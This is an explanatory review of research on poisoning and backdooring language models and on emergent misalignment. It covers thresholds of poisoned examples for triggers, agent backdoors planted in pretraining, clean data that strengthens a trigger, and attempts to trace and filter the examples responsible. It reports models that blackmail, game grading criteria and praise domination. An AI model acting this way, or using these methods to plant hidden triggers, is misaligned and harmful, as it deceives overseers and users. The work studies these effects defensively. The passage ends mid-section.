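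The planted behavior was to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Gibberish is easy to measure because it has very high perplexity, a measure of how hard text is to predict. The researchers compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger on 300 test prompts, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

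The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016% of the dataset for the largest. They had much the same effect on both models, even though their share of the largest model's dataset was about 22 times smaller.

Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could have hidden a real effect of dilution by clean text. The extra versions of the two smaller sizes help rule this out. Within each size, the amount of clean text varied fourfold, and the attack remained about equally effective.

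A second experiment planted a different behavior, switching from English to German. The researchers continued the pretraining of a model with 6.9 billion weights and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, but it took more examples when many of them fell into the same batch, the group of examples that a model learns from in one update. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, in which case the number of updates may matter more than the number of poisoned examples.

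The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where the planted behavior was to answer harmful questions when the trigger was present. For Llama-3.1-8B, they fitted the formula

success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the total number of examples and β the number of poisoned ones. With 30 poisoned examples, it gives a success rate of 80% in a dataset of 1,000 and 76% in a dataset of 100,000. Three or four more poisoned examples would make up the difference. The formula is only a convenient fit to the tested range, but it shows how weak the effect of dilution was.

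### Why dilution made so little difference

A likely reason is that the clean data hardly ever contain the trigger. Each poisoned document trains the model to respond to the trigger in a certain way, and adding more clean documents does little to counteract that training.

Clean training can still weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues stopped including poisoned examples, further pretraining on clean data slowly weakened the language switch. In fine-tuning, training on all the poisoned examples first and then on 100,000 clean ones brought the success rate close to zero. Scattering poisoned examples through the data probably works better because the model continues to train on new ones.

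Training that directly opposes the behavior works much faster. After planting the language switch in GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers trained it to answer German questions in English. Between 50 and 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor, and 100 or more brought its success rate below 30%. In the model with 6.9 billion weights, similar training almost eliminated the backdoor. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't choose examples to oppose it, though ordinary safety training might oppose a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers.

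The main experiment did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant. Gibberish is also a simple and fairly harmless behavior, and the largest model was much smaller than leading systems. The figure of 250 therefore comes from one behavior in one kind of training, and there is no reason to expect the same threshold elsewhere.

### Thresholds for more serious behavior

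Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, planted a hidden harmful action in an agent that otherwise worked normally. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B 161 times, each time with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They counted the backdoor as installed if the agent took the action on at least 90% of requests containing the trigger.

No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when they made up nearly half of the data. Installation became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples. A control model trained on only the clean half of the full dataset never took the action in 1,000 tests with the trigger.

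Near the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with success rates between 23% and 99.7%, although their training losses were almost identical. A single failed run is therefore weak evidence that a given number of examples is safe.

The threshold is far higher than in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo, where 50 to 90 examples were enough for the language switch to succeed more than 80% of the time. The studies used different behaviors, models, training settings and definitions of success, so the gap can't be attributed to the behavior alone. Changing only the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, raised the number of examples GPT-3.5 Turbo needed from 20 to 90. The study of agents also varied the amount of clean data only fourfold, so it is a much weaker test of dilution than the earlier fine-tuning experiments, which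 varied it a hundredfold.

For pretraining, the best evidence on agents comes from Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of three sizes from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. Each model then went through clean supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning to become an agent. With the more effective of two triggers, the finished agents took the planted action at these rates, averaged over three runs:

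| Model size | At least one success in 32 attempts | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 50.9% |

The first column matters to an attacker who can try repeatedly, and the second better shows how the agent usually behaves. With the other trigger, the largest model succeeded at least once on 10.5% of prompts and in 1.8% of single attempts.

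Models trained the same way but without poisoned text never took the action, with or without a trigger, which links the action to the poisoning. The poisoned agents took it in at most 0.06% of attempts without the trigger. Ordinary tests of ability would not have revealed the problem, since the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

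Clean fine-tuning even made the backdoor more visible. The largest model's 32-attempt rate rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues attribute the lower rate after pretraining to the base model not yet having learned the format in which an agent receives requests and acts. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning then barely changed the rate.

All three model sizes were trained on the same amounts of clean and poisoned text, so the comparison is a fair test of model size but can't show whether the count or the share of poisoned documents matters. The 0.1% share in the main experiment corresponds to roughly 500,000 poisoned documents. Smaller tests, mostly on datasets scaled to model size, used far fewer. With 250 documents, the success rate was zero at every size. With 2,500, it was at most 1.4% in 32 attempts on the main tests.

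With 50,000 documents and the less effective trigger, the 32-attempt rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% from the smallest model to the largest. Neither a constant count nor a constant share explains this pattern. But each figure comes from a single run, and three runs of the largest model at the full dose ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%. The experiments show that this behavior needs far more than 250 documents to survive clean post-training, but they don't establish a threshold.

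The effect of model size may also depend on what the attacker plants. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), the poisoned text pushed models toward one answer over another. The effect on base models was roughly stable across sizes, but larger models kept less of it after clean fine-tuning. A model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. We can't assume, then, that larger models retain every planted behavior better.

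### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) reports cases in which clean data made the poisoning work. Other experiments suggest that clean data has little effect on a planted behavior or slowly weakens it.

In their main experiment, they instructed a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. The examples contained no German, but such lists can carry a trait, as mentioned earlier. They then fine-tuned the original model on 5,000 of these examples and asked it ordinary questions, but it never answered in German.

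Next they added 100,000 clean examples, in which the original model had continued lists for other users without the German instruction. The fine-tuned model answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt contained the name, and never when the prompt contained a different name or no name.

Extra training does not explain the change. Training on the 5,000 poisoned examples alone for as many steps still gave 0%, and training on twenty times as many poisoned examples without clean data gave at most 4%. With the total held at 30,000 examples, the rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the data was poisoned, and it was zero when the data was all clean or all poisoned.

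The clean data had to resemble the poisoned data. When the researchers replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, the rate of German answers fell back to zero. The poisoned data also needed a distinguishing cue. Removing the names from all examples eliminated the effect in each of nine settings.

Harmful behavior showed a weaker version of the pattern. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of gaming a task's grading criteria, with a system prompt that asked for this. Before training, 4.3% of the model's answers to unrelated questions under that prompt were misaligned. The figure rose to 6.7% when all 970 training examples were of this kind, and to 15.7% when only 20% were and the rest were clean.

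### A two-variable explanation

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression on two variables, the task and the trigger. In the German experiment, the task is continuing a list of numbers and the trigger is the name. Let t be how strongly the model associates German with the task, and g how strongly it associates German with the trigger.

A poisoned example contains both the task and the trigger, and it comes from a model inclined toward German, so t + g should be close to 1. A clean example contains only the task and comes from a model without that inclination, so t should be close to 0. Fine-tuning also tends to keep a model near its starting point, which the regression represents as a penalty on both associations. With P poisoned and C clean examples, the model minimizes

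P(1 − t − g)² + Ct² + 50t² + 1,500g²

Clarke and colleagues chose the values 50 and 1,500 for illustration. The penalty on g is larger because they assume the model represents a name much more weakly than a whole task, so it would have to change more to attach German to the name.

Setting the slopes for t and g to zero gives

g = 1 / (1 + 1,500/P + 1,500/(50 + C))

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | German tied to the task (t) | German tied to the trigger (g) |
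|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| 50 | 100,000 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

Without clean examples, the model could learn to associate German with either the task or the trigger, and the task is easier to learn. Clean examples rule out the task, which leaves the trigger. The test questions may contain the name, but none of them call for lists of numbers, so only g affects the answers.

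The last row shows that clean data can't make up for too few poisoned examples. This is consistent with experiments in which Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned examples alongside 100,000 clean ones to learn the behavior. However, 0.76 is close to the observed 72% only by coincidence, because the constants were not estimated from the data.

The regression predicts that poisoned examples alone will never be enough, but 50,000 of them planted the German behavior in another model, Gemma-3-4b-it. Examples of risky financial advice also made a model misaligned without clean data. Adding clean data left that misalignment unchanged or slightly stronger on prompts with the trigger, but the researchers don't count this as the same effect because the poisoned examples already worked alone. The language-model experiments used two small models and almost always fine-tuned them by training only a small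 set of added weights, so it is unclear how common the effect is in practice.

Pallakonda and colleagues' results fit the idea that the contrast between clean and poisoned examples ties a behavior to its trigger. When the training data had at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors appeared on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit.

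In the German experiment, the poisoned and clean examples jointly cause the behavior, because removing either group stops it. A removal test would therefore hold each group fully responsible for the behavior, although no one would think of filtering out the clean examples. A developer who trained a test model only on the suspicious examples would see no German, and might wrongly conclude that those examples were safe to add to a larger dataset.

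### General damage depends on the share

Poisoning can also make a model worse at everything, and here dilution does help. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a controlled share of the pretraining text and measured how much the model's perplexity on clean text rose, compared with a clean model that had the same design and training. The increase approximately followed a power law:

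perplexity with poison / perplexity without − 1 ≈ K × ε^a

where ε is the poisoned share, and K and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. If a is 1, a share twenty times smaller does a twentieth of the damage. If a is 0.5, it does between a fourth and a fifth. In the 250-document experiment, a similar reduction in the share made almost no difference to the backdoor.

The exponents in their training runs were, surprisingly, not whole numbers. If a small share of bad data shifts the weights by an amount proportional to ε, the damage should normally grow with ε², because the clean model is at a minimum of its loss, and near a minimum the loss rises with the square of the distance.

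Halder and colleagues show that rare but informative examples can change the exponent. In their simplified model, damage depends on how much clean data there is for each thing to be learned. Poisoning shifts everything slightly when clean data is plentiful, but when it is scarce, a single poisoned example can badly distort one thing and leave most others untouched. For one setting of the model, the exponent is 1 with plentiful clean data and 0.5 with scarce clean data. They can solve this model exactly, but applying it to real language models requires further assumptions.

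The contrast with backdoors makes sense because the experiments measure different things. Perplexity on clean text is an average over everything the model has learned, so a tiny amount of bad data barely affects it. A backdoor is one response to one trigger, and the poisoned documents may be the only training examples of that trigger.

### What about harm that nobody planted?

Planted examples all teach the same response to the same cue, and the rest of the training data rarely contains that cue. Ordinary harmful text on the web is usually much more varied, and models also train on a great deal of harmless text about the same subjects. We should therefore expect harmless data to weaken the effect of ordinary harmful text more than the effect of planted examples.

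The financial-advice experiment supports this. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of risky advice with no trigger, and 19% to 25% of its answers to other questions became misaligned. Adding 30,000 clean examples of general instructions lowered that to 3.4% to 6.4%, about the same as the original model's 4.8%. A trigger protected the behavior from this dilution. When the same number of risky examples carried a trigger, the model still gave misaligned answers about half the time with the trigger present, despite the 30,000 clean examples.

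Clarke and colleagues suggest that an accidental cue could do the same when a developer trains one model on the outputs of several specialized ones. If the model that supplied the medical examples had an unwanted trait, medical questions could become the trigger, and the other models' outputs would provide the clean contrast. Nobody appears to have tested this.

The poisoning experiments show that a harmful pattern can matter even if it makes up a tiny share of the data. A developer can't dismiss a few hundred consistent examples just because billions of clean tokens surround them, and has to judge a filter by how many such examples it misses. But the experiments start with chosen examples and measure what those examples can do. If an ordinary model misbehaves, 250 documents might be responsible, 250,000 might each have contributed a little, or any few hundred of those 250,000 might have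 been enough. To find out which, researchers have to start from the behavior and work back to the data.

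## When narrow bad training makes a model broadly harmful, are some examples to blame?

Researchers have done this most thoroughly for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model broadly harmful. The training sets are small, so it is practical to remove part of one, retrain the model and see what changes.

The effect became known in February 2025. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered only with code that had a security flaw, with no comment or warning. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. But it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers praised Nazi ideology or stated that AI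 should enslave humans.

To measure this, they asked eight open-ended questions many times and had another model score the answers for harm, leaving out incoherent ones. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% before fine-tuning. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

Three control experiments narrowed down the cause. Training on secure code did not produce similar misalignment, and neither did training the model to comply with harmful requests. The third control used the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. This didn't produce broad misalignment either, so Betley and colleagues suggest that the model generalizes from the apparent intent behind the code. However, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later found in *Conditional misalignment* that GPT-4.1 does become misaligned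 after this third kind of training, but shows it only when the test question resembles the training prompts.

### Removing a fifth of the bad advice

Many datasets besides insecure code have this effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it with bad advice on subjects such as health, careers and car maintenance. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, used three of their datasets to test whether every bad example contributes equally.

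In the main experiment, Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They then asked it 44 questions, ten times each. About 45% of the answers were misaligned, compared with less than 5% before fine-tuning. They scored every example with influence functions, removed 20% of the data (1,180 examples) in various ways, and retrained the model 12 times for each:

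| Examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| 20% that a safety classifier rated most harmful | little change |
| 20% that a safety classifier rated least harmful | about 47% |

The smaller amount of training doesn't explain these differences, because repeating some of the remaining examples to make up for the missing ones gave almost the same results. The ranking also didn't depend on having seen all the test questions, since scores based on half of them worked about as well on the full set.

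Some examples clearly matter more than others, but the examples are also highly redundant. Fine-tuning raised the misalignment rate by at least 40 percentage points. If each example had added an equal share of that increase, removing any fifth of them would have lowered the rate by at least 8 points. Removing a random fifth barely changed the rate, and removing even the most influential fifth lowered it by only 5 points.

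Keep-only tests show the redundancy more directly. Training on a random 5% of the data, or about 295 examples, produced a slightly higher misalignment rate than training on the full dataset, though the rate ranged from about 20% to 60% depending on which 5% was used. One pass through 1% of the data, or 59 examples, had little effect. But most of the misalignment returned when the model trained repeatedly on the 59 most influential examples for as long as a full-dataset run. Training for just as long on the 59 least influential examples barely raised the rate.

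A few hundred bad examples are therefore enough to make a model broadly harmful, and preventing this by deleting examples would mean removing nearly all the bad ones. Deleting the most influential 95% would still leave the model misaligned about 20% of the time.

### Strength matters more than number

Paulo and colleagues sorted the examples by influence, divided them into ten equal groups and trained a separate model on each. The model trained on the most influential tenth had a rate about 20 points above that of a model trained on a random tenth, and the model trained on the least influential tenth had a rate about 20 points below it. The groups in between mostly followed the ranking, so the differences ran through the whole dataset rather than separating a few harmful examples from a harmless remainder.

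Most of these results fit the rule that, once there are a few hundred bad examples, the misalignment rate depends on their average strength and hardly at all on their number. Suppose that the ten groups, each used alone, give rates that rise in equal steps from 25% to 65%, averaging 45%. The average falls to 41% without the top two groups and rises to 49% without the bottom two. The measured rates were about 40% and almost 55%, so the rule predicts the fall well but underestimates the rise. The rule also explains how deleting bad advice can make a model worse. The least influential examples can cause misalignment on their own, but they lower the average when mixed with stronger ones.

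Reading the examples gives some idea of what makes them influential. One of the ten most influential responses advises someone returning to work after three years to claim they were undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the ten least influential recommends a beginners' course to a software engineer with 14 years of experience who asked for an advanced one. A judge model tended to rate influential examples as more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but the correlations were only moderate. Choosing examples by these qualities also changed the misalignment rate less than choosing them by influence.

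In apparent contrast, Wang and colleagues found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. The scoring may explain the difference, because models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd or satirical answers, which the grader counted as incoherent instead of misaligned.

Some of the difference between examples may reflect how well they teach the narrow task. After training on only the least influential fifth of the examples, the model gave bad career advice slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% after training on all of them.

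### Why models rank the examples differently

Paulo and colleagues also tested ten models from the Qwen and Llama families. In all of them, removing the most influential fifth of the training examples left less misalignment than removing the least influential fifth. But the most influential examples often differed from model to model. For car advice, the correlation between two models' rankings was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, and for career and education advice it was sometimes negative. Two training runs of the same model gave correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so chance variation between runs explains only part of the difference between models.

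Retraining confirmed that the disagreement matters. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores usually worked, but less well than filtering with OLMo's own scores. Models from the same family were not consistently better substitutes.

The study doesn't establish why the rankings differ, but it may be because the models already predict different things before fine-tuning. Training on a response that one model gives a low probability may change another model very little if it already considers that response likely. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) provides related evidence that a model's state before fine-tuning matters. It used a model's internal activity on test prompts before fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards, and the predictions explained between 22% and 52% of the variation. This result concerns which questions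 get bad answers and doesn't identify the training examples that cause them.

### How much bad data does a mixture need?

All the advice in the main EleutherAI experiment was bad, whereas real training sets mix good and bad examples. Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad responses. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but with code it appeared only when 75% of the examples were insecure and the rest secure. An internal feature associated with toxic characters became more active at only 5% bad data, when the tests still showed no misalignment. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports a lower threshold, with sharp drops in GPT-4o's safety and task performance when 10% of its fine-tuning data was incorrect.

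No single threshold is likely to hold in general, because the result depends heavily on the test. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations instead of secure code. On the standard questions, misalignment stayed below 0.4% in GPT-4o and 2.1% in GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. They then added a system prompt that told the model to write its answer as a Python string, which made the questions look more like the training data:

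| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o with the coding prompt | GPT-4.1 with the coding prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Some misalignment remained even when only 5% of the training data was insecure code. The benign conversations had taught the models to behave well in ordinary conversation, but code still triggered the bad behavior. This resembles the German experiment described earlier, in which clean examples made a behavior depend on a name.

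The cue can also be a nontechnical topic, such as fish. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. After this training, 8.7% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

The coding results also show that many of the insecure examples in a mixture are redundant. Cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% lowered GPT-4o's misalignment rate by less than 3 percentage points. A filter that removed most of the bad examples could therefore leave this hidden misalignment almost unchanged, and the standard questions would not reveal it.

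Later training on good data has a similar weakness. When Wang and colleagues took a model that insecure code had made misaligned and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of its answers were still misaligned. But when Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on insecure code and then on 10,000 benign conversations, it could still give misaligned answers to prompts with coding cues.

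### The task matters more than the topic

A test prompt can resemble a training prompt in topic, such as medicine, or in task, such as giving advice. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, separated topic from task by building 12 datasets, one for each combination of three topics (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing). They fine-tuned models on the bad responses from one dataset at a time and tested them on all 12.

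Misalignment spread more readily to the same task on another topic than to another task on the same topic. Training on bad medical tutoring should therefore harm a model's financial tutoring more than its critiques of medical texts. Misalignment also spread strongly between advice and tutoring, possibly because both tell the user what to do. Models gave more misaligned answers to prompts that made it easier to give a harmful answer that sounded sensible, such as an open question about a risky investment rather than a request to summarize a math passage.

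Askin and colleagues then trained a small model from scratch on artificial sequences, so they could control everything it learned. Each task had two valid answers, one of which they labeled "misaligned". Fine-tuning on the misaligned answer spread further when the model had already learned the task well. On the hardest task, raising the share of misaligned examples in pretraining from 32.5% to 100% roughly doubled the spread to other topics, from about 7% to 15%, but it hardly changed the spread on the easiest task. Because the labels had no harmful meaning, the experiment shows how behaviors generalize but not whether harmful ones generalize differently.

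An earlier version of the paper, *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer*, calls this account "data-mediated transfer". The effect of a bad example, on this account, depends on the structure of the data, what the model already knows and the question someone asks later. An influence score therefore describes an example in a particular setting, which fits the finding that models rank the same examples differently.

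Paulo and colleagues' rankings were nevertheless fairly stable across test questions. They grouped the questions into everyday advice, opinions and worldview, and safety, and a ranking based on one group also worked well on the others. But all the questions were conversational, so a ranking based on them might do worse at predicting which examples would corrupt a model's summaries or code.

### Where the harmful character comes from

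A few hundred pieces of bad career advice can hardly teach a model to admire dictators from scratch. Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn many characters during pretraining, including villains, and that fine-tuning on bad responses strengthens the villains because this makes the responses easier to predict. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports the claim about pretraining. In two families of open models, internal representations of such characters formed early in pretraining and persisted through later training.

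Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the kind of text behind these characters. They started with 23 internal features that made four open models misaligned when strengthened, then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated the features. Many of the top documents were about fictional villains, domination or coercive control, while others shared only a sarcastic or mocking tone. Most were blogs, opinion posts and fan pages about fictional characters. For some features, no topic made up more than 10% of the top documents, so the source seems to be more a widespread style of writing than a few harmful texts.

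Vetter and colleagues next fine-tuned models on the documents themselves. They selected documents for three of the features, cleaned them up and paired each with a suitable user prompt. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a run where 32% of the answers were incoherent. They then had GPT-4o-mini write new prompts and responses inspired by the same documents. Fine-tuning on these raised Gemma 3 27B's misalignment rate to 10.4%, with less than 10% of answers incoherent. Synthetic examples inspired by random documents produced a rate of only 4.0% in the same model at the same learning rate. So the documents' content mattered, but only in a suitable form. The experiment can't show whether the question-and-answer format or the style of model-written text made the difference.

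One interpretation they offer is that fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the assistant's role, and the synthetic examples only indicate which one. This would also explain why the bad-advice examples are redundant. If thousands of examples indicate the same character, a few hundred are enough to select it, and removing a fifth makes little difference.

The evidence for a link to pretraining is still indirect. A document can strongly activate a feature without having helped create it. The four models' own pretraining data is not public, so Vetter and colleagues searched a similar open collection. A direct test would be to repeat the pretraining without such documents, but they could not afford to do this.

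### Are the datasets too uniform?

The examples may be redundant partly because of how researchers build these datasets. In the advice experiments, one model wrote all the bad responses on a subject from similar instructions. Removing a random fifth leaves a dataset made up entirely of similar bad responses, so the model probably wouldn't change much. In the *Peer Review File* for the *Nature* paper, a referee raised the related objection that in practice probably only a small fraction of a dataset would be unsafe, and the paper had not tested whether that was enough to make a model broadly harmful.

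Experiments on mixed datasets address part of the objection. Paulo and colleagues repeated their experiment with half good and half bad advice. A random 20% of this mixture still made the model misaligned, but the least influential 20% caused no misalignment. In the all-bad data, even the least influential examples made the model misaligned. This fits the earlier finding by Kowal and colleagues that the most influential part of a half-benign dataset can do more harm than the whole. Deleting examples can also work much better in a mixture, as it did when Rosser and Lee used a judge model to filter out the bad financial advice.

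Uniformity could also hide differences between examples. Responses from the same model and the same kind of instruction should have unusually similar effects, yet the most and least influential tenths of the career advice differed by about 40 points. The bad examples in ordinary training data probably vary much more, so a few of them might matter more than any single piece of bad career advice did.

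But in the data a developer collects for ordinary purposes, bad examples may be much rarer than in these mixtures, and nobody has labeled them in advance.

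## Can the unwanted behavior of an ordinarily trained model be traced to particular examples?

Three studies from 2026 tried to remove unwanted behaviors from assistants trained on realistic data by finding the examples responsible, deleting them and retraining. In the first study, deletion mostly failed. It also failed in the second, but replacing the responses in the same examples worked. In the third, deletion removed most of a harmful behavior.

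### Which stage of training to search

A model is trained in several stages, so it helps to know which stage to search for the examples behind a behavior. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) compared the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, which had gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning, with versions that had only pretraining and SFT. The tests included moral dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, a programming task that tempts the model to cheat, and 50,000 anonymized user prompts. The two versions of each model scored much the same, so most of what these tests measure seems to be in place by the end of SFT.

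The comparison doesn't separate the effect of SFT from that of pretraining, and the team warns against applying the result to other model families. One reader suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety may have been weak. Reinforcement learning could also have had an indirect effect if it gave an earlier model some behavior and the new model then learned that behavior from SFT responses the earlier model wrote.

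*where do llm values come from* (2026) found a similar pattern in an open model, OLMo 3 7B. It tested the model throughout training with 43,960 questions, each an implicit choice between two of 265 values. The model's ranking of these values changed most during SFT on instructions and during preference training, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse responses. Reinforcement learning changed the ranking very little, perhaps because it rewarded only answers that could be checked automatically. SFT made the model more cautious, and preference training partly reversed this.

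### Deleting the examples that seem responsible

Rosser and Lee, whose control experiment with financial advice appeared earlier, mainly wanted to know where an assistant's everyday habits come from. They started with OLMo 3 7B as it was after midtraining and fine-tuned it on 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of its published SFT data with the same mix of categories. To save computing time, they trained only a small set of added weights. They then chose seven behaviors that were more common after this training:

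- using bold type and other formatting;
- presenting both sides of an issue;
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism;
- leaning politically liberal;
- leaning toward the Chinese Communist Party's positions;
- telling users that their feelings are valid;
- refusing harmful requests and steering the user elsewhere.

Few of these behaviors are unsafe, and developers want the last one. But they are broad and nobody planted them, so they are a better guide to ordinary unwanted behavior than a backdoor is.

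For each behavior, Rosser and Lee ranked all the examples with EK-FAC, an activation score, a probe and a language-model judge. They removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained the model and asked it 100 test questions. Removing the top 10% worked no better than removing examples at random for any behavior except refusal, and removing 25% helped little more. Removing the examples ranked highest by the probe appeared to reduce talk of ethical frameworks, but that training run had largely failed to produce an assistant. The resulting model's scores on all the other behaviors were also similar to those of the model before fine-tuning.

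The remark about feelings is the most surprising case. Only about 50 of the 25,000 documents (0.2%) combine "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". Whichever method ranked the documents, removing the top 2,500 did not make the model say it less often.

The scoring methods can work when the source is obvious. In the control experiment, filtering with the judge eliminated the misalignment, and filtering with the probe nearly eliminated it. But that task was much easier, because half of the data was bad and each method removed half of the dataset instead of a tenth or a quarter. The methods could still miss subtler sources.

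A keep-only test gives stronger evidence that the behaviors don't depend on particular examples. Rosser and Lee trained the model on coding problems alone, and six of the seven behaviors still appeared, although bold type and validating feelings were weaker than with the full data. A model is unlikely to learn political opinions, or how to discuss both sides of an issue, from coding problems. Training only on reasoning and science problems gave similar results.

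Refusal was again the exception, since it did not increase after training on code. Adding the examples that the judge or the probe had ranked highest for refusal made the model start refusing. Removing such examples reduced the behavior and adding them restored it, which is good evidence that they were its source.

They also stripped the bold markers from the training documents, but this did not reduce the share of answers that contained bold type. This measure counts an answer with one bold word the same as an answer with many, so it could miss a drop in how much bold type the model used.

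### Were the behaviors there before fine-tuning?

Deleting fine-tuning examples can't remove the original source of a behavior that the model learned earlier. Rosser and Lee raise this serious objection to treating the result as a test of filtering in general. OLMo's midtraining data resembled its fine-tuning data, and some of the midtraining data came from an older dataset that OLMo's developers also used for SFT.

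They consider two explanations. SFT may teach the habits through weak signals spread over nearly all the examples. Or the model may already have learned one or more assistant personas, each a bundle of behaviors, and SFT may only make it adopt such a persona more consistently. If the second explanation is right, almost any assistant-like data, including data about code, would bring out the whole bundle.

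Several checks favor the second explanation for most of the habits. Before fine-tuning, the model often strayed from the question, and a judge rated only 14.5% of its responses as usable assistant answers, compared with 49% afterwards. Some of its low scores on the seven behaviors may therefore reflect a failure to answer. Rosser and Lee counted only the usable answers and, in a separate check, made the model without fine-tuning begin its reasoning with "Okay". Most behaviors moved closer to the fine-tuned model's levels, and some reached them. Clear gaps remained for bold type, validating feelings and refusal.

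They also took responses from the official SFT model, cut them off just before a behavior appeared, and had the models from before and after SFT continue them. The results suggested that SFT had taught only refusal and the validation of feelings. The persona explanation doesn't easily account for the validation of feelings, which seems to have been newly taught, yet filtering didn't remove it.

Finally, they repeated parts of the experiment on a version of OLMo that had not gone through midtraining. It needed four times as much fine-tuning to become a coherent assistant. Filtering worked somewhat better on this version, especially for validating feelings, and training on a narrow subject reproduced less of the full model's behavior. We would expect both results if midtraining normally supplies the persona. But models that showed less of a behavior were often worse assistants in general, so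 some of the apparent benefit of filtering may have come from weaker training.

### Replacing responses instead of deleting them

In June 2026, Google DeepMind published *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, which studied the same problem in a much more capable model, Gemini 3 Flash. The paper examined three traits. The model expressed distress when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong, doubted that the year was 2026 when asked to summarize documents from that year, and resorted to blackmail in a modified version of the scenario with the executive's affair.

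Another model, called the teacher, often writes the responses in SFT data. The researchers used this to design a swap test for training data:

1. They chose a second training process, that of Olmo 3, whose finished model did not show the traits.
2. They took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's SFT data and trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on them with Olmo's original responses, which two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, had written.
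3. They trained the pretrained Gemini again on the same prompts, this time with responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Any difference between the two resulting models must come from the responses (or from chance).
4. They selected a group of prompts that might matter, used one teacher's responses for that group and the other's for the rest, and retrained.
5. For comparison, they dropped the selected prompts entirely and retrained.

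Blackmail and date confusion persisted after training on Gemini's responses but not after training on Olmo's. The trained model's rates also tended to follow the teacher's with two other teachers, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. Distress, by contrast, fell when the prompts changed and hardly depended on which model wrote the responses.

The finished Olmo model may have avoided blackmail only because it wasn't capable enough to notice the opportunity. This is less of a concern in the swap test, which trained Gemini each time. Gemini noticed the opportunity only slightly less often after training on Olmo's responses than after training on the other teachers', and when it did notice, it was least likely to blackmail after training on Olmo's.

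Google DeepMind had listed seven possible reasons why filtering fails. For blackmail and date confusion, the results bear on them as follows:

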